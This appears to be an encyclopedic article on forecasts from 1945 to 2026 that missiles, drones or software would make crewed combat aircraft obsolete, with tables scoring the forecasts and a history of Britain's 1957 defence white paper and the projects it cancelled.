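# Forecasts that crewed combat aircraft would soon be obsolete, 1957 to 2026, and why their dates kept slipping

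## What a combat aircraft's crew does, and what would count as replacing it

Combat aircraft are the fighters, interceptors, strike aircraft and bombers that armed forces use to attack targets in the air and on the ground. Most fighters carry one person, some carry two, and large bombers carry more. Since the 1940s, ministers, generals, legislators and industrialists have forecast that missiles, remote control or software would soon do the work of these crews. In 1957 a British defence white paper made one such forecast the basis of national policy. Air forces were still ordering crewed fighters in 2026. How wrong the forecasts were depends on which parts of the crew's work a machine has to take over, and on what "obsolete" means.

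### The jobs of a combat aircraft

Interception means reaching an incoming aircraft and stopping it. The Royal Australian Air Force describes the wider defensive mission as detecting, identifying, intercepting and destroying whatever the enemy sends. Identifying matters as much as destroying, because in peacetime an interception usually ends with a crew looking at a stray or probing aircraft and escorting it away. Strictly, an interceptor is a fighter built mainly to catch bombers.

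Air superiority is a broader aim. The U.S. Air Force manual *Counterair Operations* (2019) defines it as enough control of the air for one side to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from enemy aircraft and missiles. To gain it, fighters sweep an area for enemy aircraft and escort other aircraft over hostile territory. Suppression of air defences means destroying, jamming or otherwise disrupting the radars, guns and missiles on the ground that threaten those aircraft.

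Strike means attacking surface targets, from tanks close to friendly troops to factories far behind the front. Nuclear delivery is a form of strike under far tighter political control. Reconnaissance means gathering pictures and signals. Specialised aircraft often do this, though fighters and bombers have always done some of it.

A single aircraft can do several of these jobs, sometimes in one flight. Other weapons can do some of them too. Air defence, for example, can rely on fighters, guns or surface-to-air missiles, which are fired at aircraft from the ground or a ship. The U.S. Air Force cites the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, when Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai worked so well that the Israeli air force could not carry out its missions with its usual tactics. Egypt's air force could not interfere with Israeli movements on the ground either, and the stalemate lasted until Israeli infantry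 attacked the batteries. Here, role displacement means that another system takes over one job in this way while crewed aircraft keep the rest.

### What the crew does

On any of these missions, the crew flies the aircraft, senses what is around it, decides what to do, authorises force, and takes responsibility for the result. In a single-seat fighter, one person does nearly all of this work, so it is easy to mistake for a single skill.

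Flying was the first part of the crew's job to be automated, through autopilots. Sensing is harder to move out of the cockpit than it looks. When the US Air Force began operating the Predator, a slow reconnaissance aircraft flown from the ground, its pilots sat in a van at a console resembling an F-16 fighter's cockpit and looked straight ahead through a television camera. The squadron's commander told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*The Robotic Air Force*, 1997) that the aircraft was not inherently hard to fly, but that the lack of a view to the sides and overhead made it in some ways more challenging than a conventional aircraft.

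Deciding means choosing where to go, what to engage and when to turn back. Modern communications let a general make some of these choices from a headquarters, and senior commanders have tried to do so in several recent operations. The U.S. Air Force advises against this in the fight for control of the air because such arrangements may break down in fast and confused combat. Its doctrine leaves these decisions at the lowest practical level, which is often the cockpit.

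Authorising force is a separate act, which a commander often performs before take-off. Rules of engagement set out what a crew may attack without asking, which may include an air-defence radar that it happens to meet. In the war in Ukraine, different people do the different parts of the work, and a typical strike by one small drone takes more people than a fighter's cockpit holds. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts the number at three to six. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

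A crew's responsibility can pass only to other people, not to a machine, because it means answering to a commander, a court or a legislature for what happened. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. It also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

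That phrase does not require manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. A person who assesses the situation and decides to send the weapon has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then operates by itself. How much judgment is "appropriate" has never been clearly defined, as the Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would partly fill this gap. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Under that wording, software could still fly a nuclear bomber, but a person would have to order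 the release.

### Three ways to take the crew out

An aircraft without people aboard needs no ejection seat, oxygen supply or cockpit instruments. It can be any size, stay up longer than a person can stay awake, and turn at 20 g, twenty times the force of gravity, which no pilot could endure. If it is lost, there is no crew to rescue. When the US Air Force lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of April 2, 2026, the operation to rescue its two airmen involved 155 aircraft, according to the CSIS paper.

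The oldest way to remove the crew is to use a missile that flies once and destroys itself. It needs someone or something to find the target, guidance good enough to hit it, and a large enough stock, because every shot uses up a missile. A person usually still chooses the target. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to find only the targets they picked. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is specific enough to count as a picked target, but "any aircraft of this model" is not. A missile can replace the crew very well in the last minutes of an attack, but it cannot fly alongside an unknown aircraft to identify it, or return with its warhead unused and go out again the next day.

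A remotely piloted aircraft can do both, because people fly it over a radio or satellite link. It needs trained operators, a ground station, cameras good enough to replace their eyes, and above all a link that works without interruption. Even when nobody interferes with the link, distance causes a delay. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, travels at least 72,000 kilometres between aircraft and ground station, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture takes that long to reach the pilot and the pilot's command takes as long to go back, so the loop takes nearly half a second before adding any human reaction time. A fighter moving at 300 metres a second covers more than 140 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters to a slow aircraft circling over a road, but it could decide a close fight between fighters. Satellites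 in lower orbits shorten the delay, but the aircraft still depends on the link.

An enemy can also cut an uncrewed aircraft's connection to its operator. CSIS calls dependence on this connection the critical weakness that uncrewed systems share, because most of them crash or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance breaks it.

Putting the pilot's work into software on board removes that weakness, at least in principle. The ability of an aircraft's software to choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one is called autonomy, and it varies widely in degree. DarkStar, a stealthy American reconnaissance aircraft of the 1990s, flew itself from take-off to landing using satellite navigation. The prototype crashed on its second flight because, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, the control software handled ground effect poorly, the change in a wing's lift and drag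 close to the runway. Even so, engineers could automate a whole flight thirty years ago for an aircraft that carried no weapons and did not have to fight.

If a combat aircraft loses the link to its operator and has only a goal to work from, its software has to plan a route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify the target and choose how to attack it. General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said in 1997 that this would take a "surrogate brain" and that it would not come cheaply or easily. CSIS judged in July 2026 that nobody had yet fielded all these abilities together, though Russia's V2U drone had come closest, and software that recognises targets or helps with navigation was already routine in Ukraine.

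Software also has to satisfy the people who would send it out armed. The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not forbid such weapons, contrary to many news reports. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attack. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive containing these rules within 90 days and to review it every year.

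The legal category depends on who selects the target, not on whether the aircraft has a crew. A crewed jet could carry an autonomous weapon, while DarkStar, which flew itself but was unarmed, would fall outside the directive.

### From requirement to retirement

An air force that wants a new aircraft first writes a requirement, a statement of what the aircraft must be able to do, such as carry two large bombs 1,500 kilometres and survive modern radar. Companies may then build one or two demonstrators to show that the riskiest ideas work. A demonstrator can fly well and still lack the weapons, sensors, durability and spare parts that a squadron needs in war. Those come in product development, when engineers design the version that the factory will build and test crews look for its faults. Production follows, then first delivery. *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a US Government Accountability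 Office (GAO) review of an early programme for an uncrewed strike aircraft, concluded that success depends on matching the requirement to the technology, design knowledge, money and time available when product development begins. Some programmes still start too early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some had entered a rapid route, meant to take five years, with technology that needed longer. GAO put the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years across the largest American weapon programmes, including those for weapons other than aircraft.

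By the time the first aircraft is delivered, the air force has paid for the design and begun to train crews, stock spares and adapt its bases. Fitting a new radar or missile to the existing aircraft then usually costs far less than developing a new one, so a type tends to serve for decades. The F-15E entered service at the end of the 1980s and was still flying combat missions in 2026. GAO observed in June 2026 that every month of delay to a successor keeps older equipment in use for longer.

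### Four tests of "obsolete"

A forecast that crewed combat aircraft will be obsolete by some date can mean at least four things, each with its own test. These tests can give very different results for the same air force. A hypothetical air force has 100 crewed fighters at $80 million each and 300 reusable drones at $1 million each. The drones have taken over reconnaissance and the suppression of air defences. The fighters do everything else, and the air force has just ordered a new crewed type to succeed them. Such a mixture is plausible, since the US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside its crewed fighters.

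| Test | What has to happen | Verdict on the invented air force |
|---|---|---|
| Role test | Crewed aircraft no longer do a particular job | Met for reconnaissance and suppression, not for the other jobs |
| Fleet test | More than half of the combat aircraft in service are uncrewed | Met: 300 of 400, or 75 per cent |
| Order test | The air force orders no new crewed type | Not met |
| Retirement test | The last crewed type leaves service | Not met |

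The fleet test is the easiest to pass and the easiest to abuse. The 300 drones make up three-quarters of the fleet by number but less than 4 per cent by purchase price, $300 million out of $8.3 billion. The result also depends on excluding weapons that fly only once. If 200 of the drones were one-way attack weapons, they would be counted as missiles, and the remaining 100 would make up exactly half of the fleet, which is not a majority.

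Under the order test, further copies and upgrades of an existing crewed type do not count as a new type. Nobody can be sure of the test's result at the time. An air force may go fifteen years between new crewed fighter types for lack of money, and in the fourteenth year it looks the same as one that will never buy another.

The retirement test is the strictest, since an air force that passes it has no crewed combat aircraft left for any job. An air force would also pass it much later than the others. Suppose the invented air force began its last crewed fighter in 2026 and took the American average of 12 years to deliver the first one. If production ran for ten years and each aircraft served for thirty, the last would retire in 2078, 52 years after the program began.

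## What the forecasts said, 1945 to 2026

Few people who forecast the end of crewed combat aircraft said which of these four things they meant, and fewer gave a date. Later writers shortened what the forecasters said. In several cases the earliest report contains a narrower claim than the famous quotation, or a claim about a different machine.

### Missiles, 1945 to 1963

The best-known forecast belongs to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. He is supposed to have said at the end of the war that the next one "may be fought by airplanes with no men in them at all". Lawrence Spinetta, a fighter pilot who had commanded a Predator squadron, quotes the sentence in a January 2011 HistoryNet article but gives no source. A newspaper report from the week Japan surrendered contains a different prediction. According to the Evening Star's *Sky Wars* (1945),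 a dispatch sent from Washington to New Zealand on 17 August, Arnold expected a time when bombers would have no crews and aerial combat "as we know it" would disappear, but he named no year.

Arnold had some evidence. He told reporters that his forces had steered bombs by television from an aircraft 15 miles away. But in another wartime project, the Army packed B-17 bombers with explosives and tried to crash them into German targets by remote control. Only one hit its target, according to HistoryNet, and it failed to explode.

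In a lecture at the Library of Congress in November 1948, Jack Northrop, the head of the aircraft company that bore his name, predicted that guided missiles would be the "main backbone" of the Air Force's offence and defence by 1960. That phrase comes from the summary in *Armed Forces Journal*'s original report, reprinted in its *Today in AFJ History* (2013). The report also quotes Northrop directly. He described a winged missile that would fly itself from the United States to any target in the Northern Hemisphere and "largely, if not completely, supplant the long range bomber", and a smaller rocket, fired from the ground, that would "almost completely replace manned fighter aircraft".

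In the same lecture he warned that "it would be suicide to stop the manufacture of our manned bombers" before the missile had proved itself beyond doubt. People who quote the forecast rarely include this warning, though it is the more useful of the two. An air force that followed it would still have its bombers, so it would lose little even if the forecast for 1960 was wrong by decades.

Quotation has distorted Major General David Baker's forecast more than any other. He told a meeting of industrial leaders in 1956 that "the manned combat aircraft will become technically obsolete in the future". *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard 2010), a history of the US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft, traces the words to the *Army, Navy, Air Force Register* of 3 November 1956, where the sentence begins with an exception for "certain types of missions". Baker was talking about ballistic missiles and pilotless cruise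 missiles, not drones, taking over from the bombers that would have had to fight their way into the Soviet Union.

The British white paper of April 1957 promised a missile system that would "in due course" replace the crewed aircraft of Fighter Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that defended Britain (quoted by the Royal Aeronautical Society). Duncan Sandys, the defence minister responsible for the paper, sounded more cautious when he presented it to the House of Commons. He said missiles would increasingly replace fighters and bombers, but "all that will not happen overnight" (Hansard, 1957). Even afterwards, he said, a very wide variety of roles would still need crewed aircraft, and he hoped young men would go on joining the Royal Air Force as pilots.

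Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made a similar forecast about attacks on the battlefield when he presented his budget for 1964. He expected crewed tactical aircraft to become more vulnerable as Soviet surface-to-air missiles improved, so that "in the longer run" the United States would "probably" have to turn increasingly to ground-to-ground missiles. *The Future of Manned Aircraft* (1963), an Air Force Magazine article written to oppose him, quotes these words. The magazine, now called Air & Space Forces Magazine, belonged to the Air Force Association, which campaigned for air power.

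### Remote control and software, 1970 to 2024

Around 1970, remotely piloted aircraft replaced missiles as the expected successor to crewed combat aircraft. In the summer of 1970, the research institute RAND and the Air Force's development command reported on a joint symposium. By Ehrhard's account, they declared such aircraft feasible for work as different as carrying supplies and fighting other aircraft. Air Force Magazine (1970) made a smaller claim that October, promising low-cost fleets for certain jobs. In *Remotely Manned Systems in Tactical Aerial Warfare*, Graham (1972), at RAND, wrote that people were preferred for detecting targets and making decisions. He saw the problem as letting them do that work safely, and he explicitly did not propose machines "to replace man in his best role".

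In 1973 Air Force Magazine ran an article called "The Robot Airplane Is Here to Stay". By 1979 the US Air Force had cancelled all its programmes for such aircraft and disbanded the group that flew them.

In 2000 the US Congress passed a law setting a goal that one-third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010. In May 2009 Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that some people saw the F-35, then in development, as the last manned fighter, and that he was "inclined to believe that". General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, forecast "an increasingly unmanned aviation service" at about the same time, though HistoryNet, which quotes him, does not date the remark.

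Ray Mabus, the US Navy secretary, went further than Mullen in April 2015. In a speech at a naval exhibition near Washington, he turned to whether his department would ever buy another crewed strike fighter after the F-35. The F-35, he said, "should be, and almost certainly will be" its last. Many readers came across the statement in a rebuttal published four months later, Mike Pietrucha's *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (2015), which opens with it.

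Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX launches American military satellites, told an Air Force audience in February 2020 that "the fighter jet era has passed". Soon afterwards he described the jet's successor as a drone fighter that a person would fly remotely, with software helping it manoeuvre. In November 2024 he wrote on X, his social network, that "manned fighter jets are obsolete in the age of drones anyway".

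Each verdict below includes only the tests that apply to what the speaker said. A hedge is any phrase that made the forecast less than certain or left some work to crews.

| Who and when | Wording | Expected replacement | Date given | Hedged? | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold, 1945 | No "crews in bombers" (newspaper's paraphrase) | Missiles, pilotless aircraft | None | No | Retirement: not met |
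| Northrop, 1948 | Missiles the "main backbone" (journal's summary) | Winged missiles, surface-to-air missiles | 1960 | Yes | Role: missed in 1960, partly met later |
| Baker, 1956 | "technically obsolete in the future" | Ballistic and cruise missiles | None | Yes | Role: met for much of nuclear delivery |
| British white paper, 1957 | "replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command" | Surface-to-air missiles | None | Yes, by Sandys | Role and order: not met |
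| McNamara, 1963 | "turn increasingly to surface-to-surface missiles" | Surface-to-surface missiles | None | Yes | Role: partly met |
| Air Force Magazine, 1970 | "low-cost fleets" for certain jobs | Remotely piloted aircraft | None | Yes | Role: partly met, decades later |
| US Congress, 2000 | "one-third" of deep-strike aircraft | Uncrewed strike aircraft | 2010 | No | Fleet: missed, though it asked for less than half |
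| Mullen, 2009 | "inclined to believe" the F-35 is the last | Uncrewed aircraft | None | Yes | Order: failed in 2025 |
| Schwartz, by 2011 | "an increasingly unmanned aviation service" | Remotely piloted aircraft | None | Yes | Fleet: no majority |
| Mabus, 2015 | "almost certainly" the Navy's last | Uncrewed aircraft | None | Yes | Order: open. Retirement: not met |
| Musk, 2020 | "the fighter jet era has passed" | Remotely piloted aircraft with some autonomy | Already past | No | Order and retirement: not met |
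| Musk, 2024 | "manned fighter jets are obsolete" | Drones | Already past | No | Order and retirement: not met |

Only two of the twelve forecasts named a year. Northrop looked 12 years ahead and Congress 10, an average of 11, but two cases are too few to show what was typical. Musk placed the change in the present or the recent past. Eight others gave no date, so the familiar complaint that the date keeps slipping doesn't fit them well. The expectation that the change is near does recur, but it often came from listeners rather than from the forecasts.

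Eight of the twelve forecasts were hedged, or nine if Arnold's "may be fought" is genuine, but some hedges were much stronger than others. Baker's exception for "certain types of missions" could cover one job or nearly all of them, which is partly why his forecast hasn't been proved wrong. Mabus's "almost certainly" barely weakens his forecast.

The forecasts that came partly true were about particular jobs. Northrop was wrong about fighters, but his forecast for nuclear delivery was some five years early. Ehrhard dates the point at which American intercontinental ballistic missiles outnumbered bombers to about 1965. Northrop was also wrong about the type of missile, which flew a ballistic path through space rather than on wings through the air.

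None of the forecasts has passed the order test or the retirement test. In March 2025, nearly sixteen years after Mullen made his forecast, the US Air Force proved it wrong by choosing Boeing to build the F-47, a new crewed fighter. Mabus's forecast covered only the Navy, so the F-47 does not contradict it. A crewed successor to the Navy's current strike fighters would, and the Navy has been planning one, called the F/A-XX.

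It is too early to judge forecasts made in 2025 and 2026, but governments' orders for aircraft in that period also show what they expected. A government that pays to develop a crewed fighter expects to need its pilots for decades. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 expected crewed F-35s and uncrewed aircraft to fly from the same carriers. The US Air Force's purchases of the crewed F-47 and uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft suggest that it also expects to use both.

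### Forecasts, goals and sales

In 2000, Congress told the armed forces to aim for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010. This was a goal, not a forecast, and legislators may set a goal they think unlikely to be met because they hope the attempt will do some good. Missing it is therefore weaker evidence of bad foresight than Northrop's miss in 1960, but better evidence of how hard the work was, because an institution with money had asked for it.

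Several of the other forecasters had a commercial interest in their predictions. Northrop's company was developing a long-range winged missile, the Snark, when he told his audience that such missiles would supplant the bomber. It was also flight-testing a crewed bomber, the YB-49, so his advice to keep building bombers suited the company as well. The enthusiasts of the 1970s also had industry support. Ehrhard records that in December 1972 companies and officers founded an association to promote remotely piloted aircraft.

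Other speakers were arguing about budgets. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had told Sandys to find £100 million in savings, according to Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through*, a historian's essay on the white paper. McNamara was defending a budget that contained no successor to the B-52 bomber. By November 2024 Musk had accepted an appointment to look for cuts in federal spending, and crewed fighters were an obvious target. Arnold used his forecast to ask for bases for the new weapons in the Marshall Islands, the Marianas, Okinawa and Tokyo, and Mabus was announcing a new senior post for uncrewed systems.

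A forecaster's interest in the outcome does not make the forecast false, and a missile maker may know more about missiles than anyone else in the debate. But a speaker who wants money moved from one weapon to another has a reason to make the change sound close and complete, and "should be, and almost certainly will be" combines a wish with a prediction. Mullen and Schwartz had less to gain. Both had made their careers in services built around crews, yet they forecast a smaller place for crews. That is a reason to give their opinions more weight as honest judgments, although Mullen was still wrong.

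### How the dissenters have fared

Opponents of these forecasts also made predictions, and their record is better on the main question than on the details.

The 1963 article in Air Force Magazine argued that crewed bombers could do things missiles could not. Commanders could recall them after launch, and crews could find targets that had moved or report what an attack had destroyed. An air force could also put more of them in the air during a crisis as a visible warning, as the United States had just done over Cuba. These arguments have lasted, and although missiles took over a large share of nuclear delivery, the United States kept its bombers and later ordered new crewed types, the B-1, B-2 and B-21.

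The same article was badly wrong about how long the B-52 would last. McNamara had told Congress that all fourteen B-52 wings would be needed until at least 1968. The article found it "hard to believe that the big bombers will survive that long", because low-level flying was wearing them out. B-52s were still in service in 2026, 63 years after the article appeared. The article was also too hopeful about new technology. It reported that many engineers thought smoothing the airflow over the wing could raise the ratio of lift to drag from 18 or 20 to between 30 and 40, and revolutionise aircraft design. No bomber or transport in service has reached a ratio of 30. The article's defence of crewed aircraft proved correct, but for reasons that had little to do with the aircraft it expected crews to fly.

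The paper was more careful than either side about whether aircraft could survive over a modern battlefield. It said that studies of the question disagreed so widely that almost any view could be supported by citing one of them. American tests had mostly consisted of shooting down drones flying at convenient heights and speeds. The paper called for long trials by an independent group, with real missiles fired at pilotless versions of front-line aircraft and crews on both sides free to improvise.

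Ehrhard cites the historian Robert Futrell, who observed that after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973 many people had the impression that modern air defences had "rendered tactical aircraft obsolete". NATO's air commanders publicly rejected this view in 1977. They were right under the order test, since their countries kept buying new types of crewed strike aircraft for decades.

Pietrucha made more predictions that can be checked than any of the others. He was a US Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions who admitted to a "monumental ego" and a low opinion of analysts who had never flown fighters in combat. His title makes two predictions. The first was that the next fighter would be manned, and the F-47 bears this out. The second concerns the fighter after that and may stay open for twenty years or more. He also thought that uncrewed wingmen for crewed aircraft were nearly within reach,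 which the Collaborative Combat Aircraft supports.

Pietrucha argues that a replacement for the pilot must be able to fly the aircraft when things break, change the plan in the middle of a mission, and fire the right weapon at the right target for the right reasons. To illustrate the first ability, he uses a Predator lost in Afghanistan in October 2012. A motor that adjusted the propeller failed, the remote crew followed a faulty checklist, and the pilot had to crash the aircraft into empty ground. Pietrucha argues that software would have contained the same faulty checklist. That is a fair point about software that only follows checklists, but it applies less to software that learns how a damaged aircraft behaves. He also made his forecast conditional on no breakthrough in machine learning, a field that has changed enormously since 2015.

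Pietrucha illustrates the third ability with an F-15E crew sent to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia on 17 April 1999. They launched a guided weapon at the given coordinates and watched the video from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact they saw a tower, then realised that it belonged to a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Pietrucha considers this a routine thing to ask of a crew but unreasonable to ask of a machine.

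The example is a good argument for human judgment but a much weaker one for putting a human in the cockpit. The officer recognised the church on a screen, without seeing it directly, and acted over a radio link, as the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft would. His link was short and nobody was jamming it, which matters a great deal in war, but a long or jammed link is a communications problem. The example doesn't show whether he needed to be in the aircraft.

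Pietrucha's test of progress has also proved a poor guide. He wrote that when people would happily put their families on an uncrewed airliner across the Atlantic in winter, the technology would be "almost a third of the way there". By late 2026 no such airliner carried passengers, yet uncrewed aircraft were attacking defended targets in Ukraine every day. The test measures whether a machine is as dependable as a crew. An airliner needs that dependability because it must almost never crash, but an air force may not need it if it can afford to send another aircraft. An army can lose cheap drones by the hundred and still gain more than it loses, so the test fits an uncrewed fighter that costs as much as a crewed one far better than it fits a drone. Pietrucha also wrote that remotely piloted aircraft worked only where air defences hardly existed, which was a fair description of American practice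 in 2015 but is now out of date.

### Why failed forecasts are easy to find

These twelve statements are not a random sample. Most are well known because crewed fighters are still flying, so people repeat the statements as foolish predictions. Aboulafia opens one such column, *The End Of History And The Last Manned Fighter?*, by observing that politicians and defence officials have for decades expected the manned fighter to die out. His first example is the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who claimed in the 1930s that "the bomber will always get through". Baldwin is included because he was wrong about fighters, but his forecast was that they would fail to stop bombers, which also had crews.

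A collection made in this way cannot yield an error rate. Suppose that officials made 100 public forecasts about the future of aircrews and that 12 famous ones failed. The error rate could be anywhere from 12 to 100 per cent, depending on how many of the other 88 failed. To find the rate, someone would have to choose the sources first, such as every budget statement by an American defence secretary since 1947, and then score every forecast in them. Even for 1957, it is unclear how common such forecasts were. The historian behind Airminded assumes that other writers were then declaring that the aeroplane's day was over, but does not know how much expert support Sandys had in public.

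People remember Arnold for what he said about pilots in August 1945, but most of the predictions he made then were right. The Evening Star lists four kinds of new weapon that he predicted. Aircraft, with or without pilots, would fly faster than sound and end aerial combat as it then existed. Guided missiles would hit small targets anywhere in the world. Atomic bombs would become far more powerful. Rockets would find and destroy fast aircraft and missiles by themselves. Supersonic flight came in 1947, the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and the missiles soon after.

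The record of the sceptics is similarly selective. Readers return to the 1963 article because crewed aircraft survived, and they overlook its confident claim that the B-52 was finished. Few people have collected the predictions that drones would never amount to much, because an air force that buys drones has no reason to look for them. Lists of vindicated sceptics and failed enthusiasts are therefore poor guides to the value of either attitude.

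The gaps are misleading too. None of the twelve statements dates from the 1980s or 1990s, perhaps because confidence sank after the American programmes collapsed in 1979, or because people collecting such forecasts preferred the drama of the missile age and the novelty of armed drones. Eleven of the statements are American and one is British, and all come from people prominent enough to have their words recorded. Soviet, Israeli and Chinese planners presumably had views too, but none are included here.

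Open-ended forecasts are also hard to judge, because they can come true but can never be proved wrong. If the last crewed bomber retired in 2078, Arnold's undated forecast would come true 133 years after he made it, while Northrop's forecast for 1960 would still be wrong.

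## Missiles in place of pilots: Britain's 1957 policy and its counterparts

The British white paper of 4 April 1957 is easier to judge than most undated forecasts because a government acted on it. Ministers stopped work on aircraft, closed squadrons and bought missiles, and their successors inherited the results. Canada, the Soviet Union and the United States made similar decisions within four years.

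### Sandys's argument

Sandys's argument started from the hydrogen bomb. In the Second World War, an air defence could wear out an attacking force by shooting down one bomber in ten on each raid, but against hydrogen bombs it would have to be almost perfect on the first night. *Nuclear Belief Systems and Individual Policy-Makers* (Betts, 2014), a doctoral thesis on Sandys, quotes the central passage of the white paper: British fighters would take a heavy toll, but "a proportion would inevitably get through", and even a dozen bombers could cause widespread devastation. To let fewer than a dozen through from a Soviet force of 200, the defenders would have had to shoot down more than 94 per cent. The Strath Report, a government study of 1955, had estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would cause 12 million civilian casualties, according to Airminded.

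If Britain could not survive such an attack, it had to deter one. Its deterrent was the V-force, a fleet of jet bombers that would carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Fighters then had only one job worth paying for, protecting those bombers' airfields. In February 1957 Sandys planned to cut Fighter Command from 480 aircraft to 280 for this smaller task.

Even that task looked temporary. Sandys told the Commons the same month that Soviet rockets would climb more than 100 miles and travel at over 5,000 miles an hour, out of reach of any fighter. Once the Soviet Union relied on such weapons, he said, Britain would have to consider "whether it is worth while retaining fighter aircraft at all". Betts notes that the Soviet Union had deployed the R-5 missile, which could reach London from East Germany, in May 1956.

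The last argument for the policy was that it would save money and manpower. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain's New Defense Policy* (1957), the Oxford historian Gibbs calculated that defence took a tenth of Britain's gross national product and two-thirds of its spending on scientific research and development. Sandys cut the coming year's budget to £1.483 billion, from the £1.7 billion needed under the old plans. Gibbs thought the saving in manpower mattered more. Sandys proposed to end conscription and shrink the forces from about 700,000 to 375,000, which the prime minister told Parliament depended on accepting nuclear weapons.

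Sandys had given two reasons for doing without interceptors: surface-to-air missiles would stop bombers better than fighters could, and there would soon be no bombers to stop. Britain would need a great many missiles for the first reason, but few missiles or fighters if the second was right. The government also cancelled Blue Envoy, a long-range surface-to-air missile far more capable than the Bloodhound it was about to buy, because Blue Envoy would arrive too late to have many targets. That decision makes sense only if the second reason mattered more. Ministers mostly expected the pilot's job to disappear, although people remember 1957 as the year when missiles were to take it over.

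Historians disagree about how far Sandys believed his own forecast. Betts quotes Martin Navias and John Baylis, who think savings drove the policy and strategy came second. Betts replies that Sandys had proposed much the same strategy in 1953, when he was minister of supply, and traces it to his wartime work on defence against German flying bombs and rockets. The drafts support both sides. On his own copy of one, Sandys justified the reform on "economic, scientific and international grounds" and left out military ones. The heads of the armed services insisted that the published paper should not present the cuts as their advice. Sandys probably believed the forecast, but he had believed it in 1953 too, and the government had not pursued his proposals then, whereas by 1957 it needed the savings.

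### The text and the legend

The white paper promised to replace Fighter Command's aircraft with missiles and ruled out better fighters in the meantime. It stated that the Royal Air Force was "unlikely to have a requirement for fighter aircraft" more advanced than the supersonic P.1, which became the Lightning, and that "work on such projects will stop". The aviation historian Tony Buttler quoted this wording in a lecture summarised in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *The 1957 Defence White Paper Cancelled Projects*.

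Both statements are drastic, but they apply only to the fighters defending Britain, not to the squadrons in Germany, the Navy's carrier aircraft or strike aircraft of any kind. The wording also grew more cautious as the drafts went round Whitehall. A prediction that ballistic missiles would supersede the bomber threat became, in the next version, a prediction that they would only add to it. On 2 April, two days before publication, someone in the Cabinet warned against ruling out supersonic bombers or better fighters for ever, since nobody could be certain that missiles would meet every need.

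When Sandys reassured the Commons on 16 April, he gave a timescale of "a good number of years" (Hansard, 1957). Betts considers these reassurances mere qualifications, added by a man who expected missiles to replace bombers outright. That may be a fair reading of Sandys, but other ministers repeated the qualifications and based plans on them. George Ward, the air secretary, said on 9 May that "for as far ahead as we can see we shall want aircrew". He named Germany, the Middle East and South-East Asia as places where British forces would go on relying on crewed aircraft (Hansard, 1957).

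The simpler version was circulating within weeks. A newsreel of 29 April, British Movietone News' *For Our Future Defence* (1957), suggested that missiles might one day replace "fighting aircraft altogether". The RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1957* still summarises the paper as a decision that "the days of manned aircraft" were ending. John Farley, later a well-known Harrier test pilot, was learning to fly jets when the paper came out. In an aviation association's *Newsletter 14*, he recalls an announcement that missiles would replace every manned fighter in the service. It worried the instructors more than the students, who had an exam to pass and gave the matter little thought. The students assumed, correctly, that there would still be fighters, and they meant to fly them.

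### What the government cancelled

The list of aircraft that Sandys is supposed to have cancelled has also grown. Airminded, for example, lists the Avro 720, the Fairey Delta 2, the Hawker P.1121 and the Saunders-Roe SR.177 as projects ended by the White Paper. Buttler checked each project and found that several had ended years earlier.

| Project | Purpose | When it ended | Did the 1957 policy end it? |
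|---|---|---|---|
| Hawker P.1083 | Faster development of the Hunter fighter | June 1953 | No |
| Avro 720 | Fighter with jet and rocket engines | April 1955 | No |
| Supermarine 545 | Faster development of the Swift fighter | December 1955 | No |
| Thin-wing Javelin | All-weather fighter | May 1956 | No |
| Fairey "Delta 3" | Large high-altitude interceptor | Days before the paper | Yes, before anyone ordered a prototype |
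| Avro 730 | Supersonic reconnaissance aircraft and bomber | April 1957 | Partly; planners also doubted it could survive |
| Saunders-Roe SR.177 | Interceptor with jet and rocket engines | June 1957 | Yes |
| Hawker P.1121 | Fighter and strike aircraft, funded by its maker | 1958 | Indirectly; the government had never ordered it |

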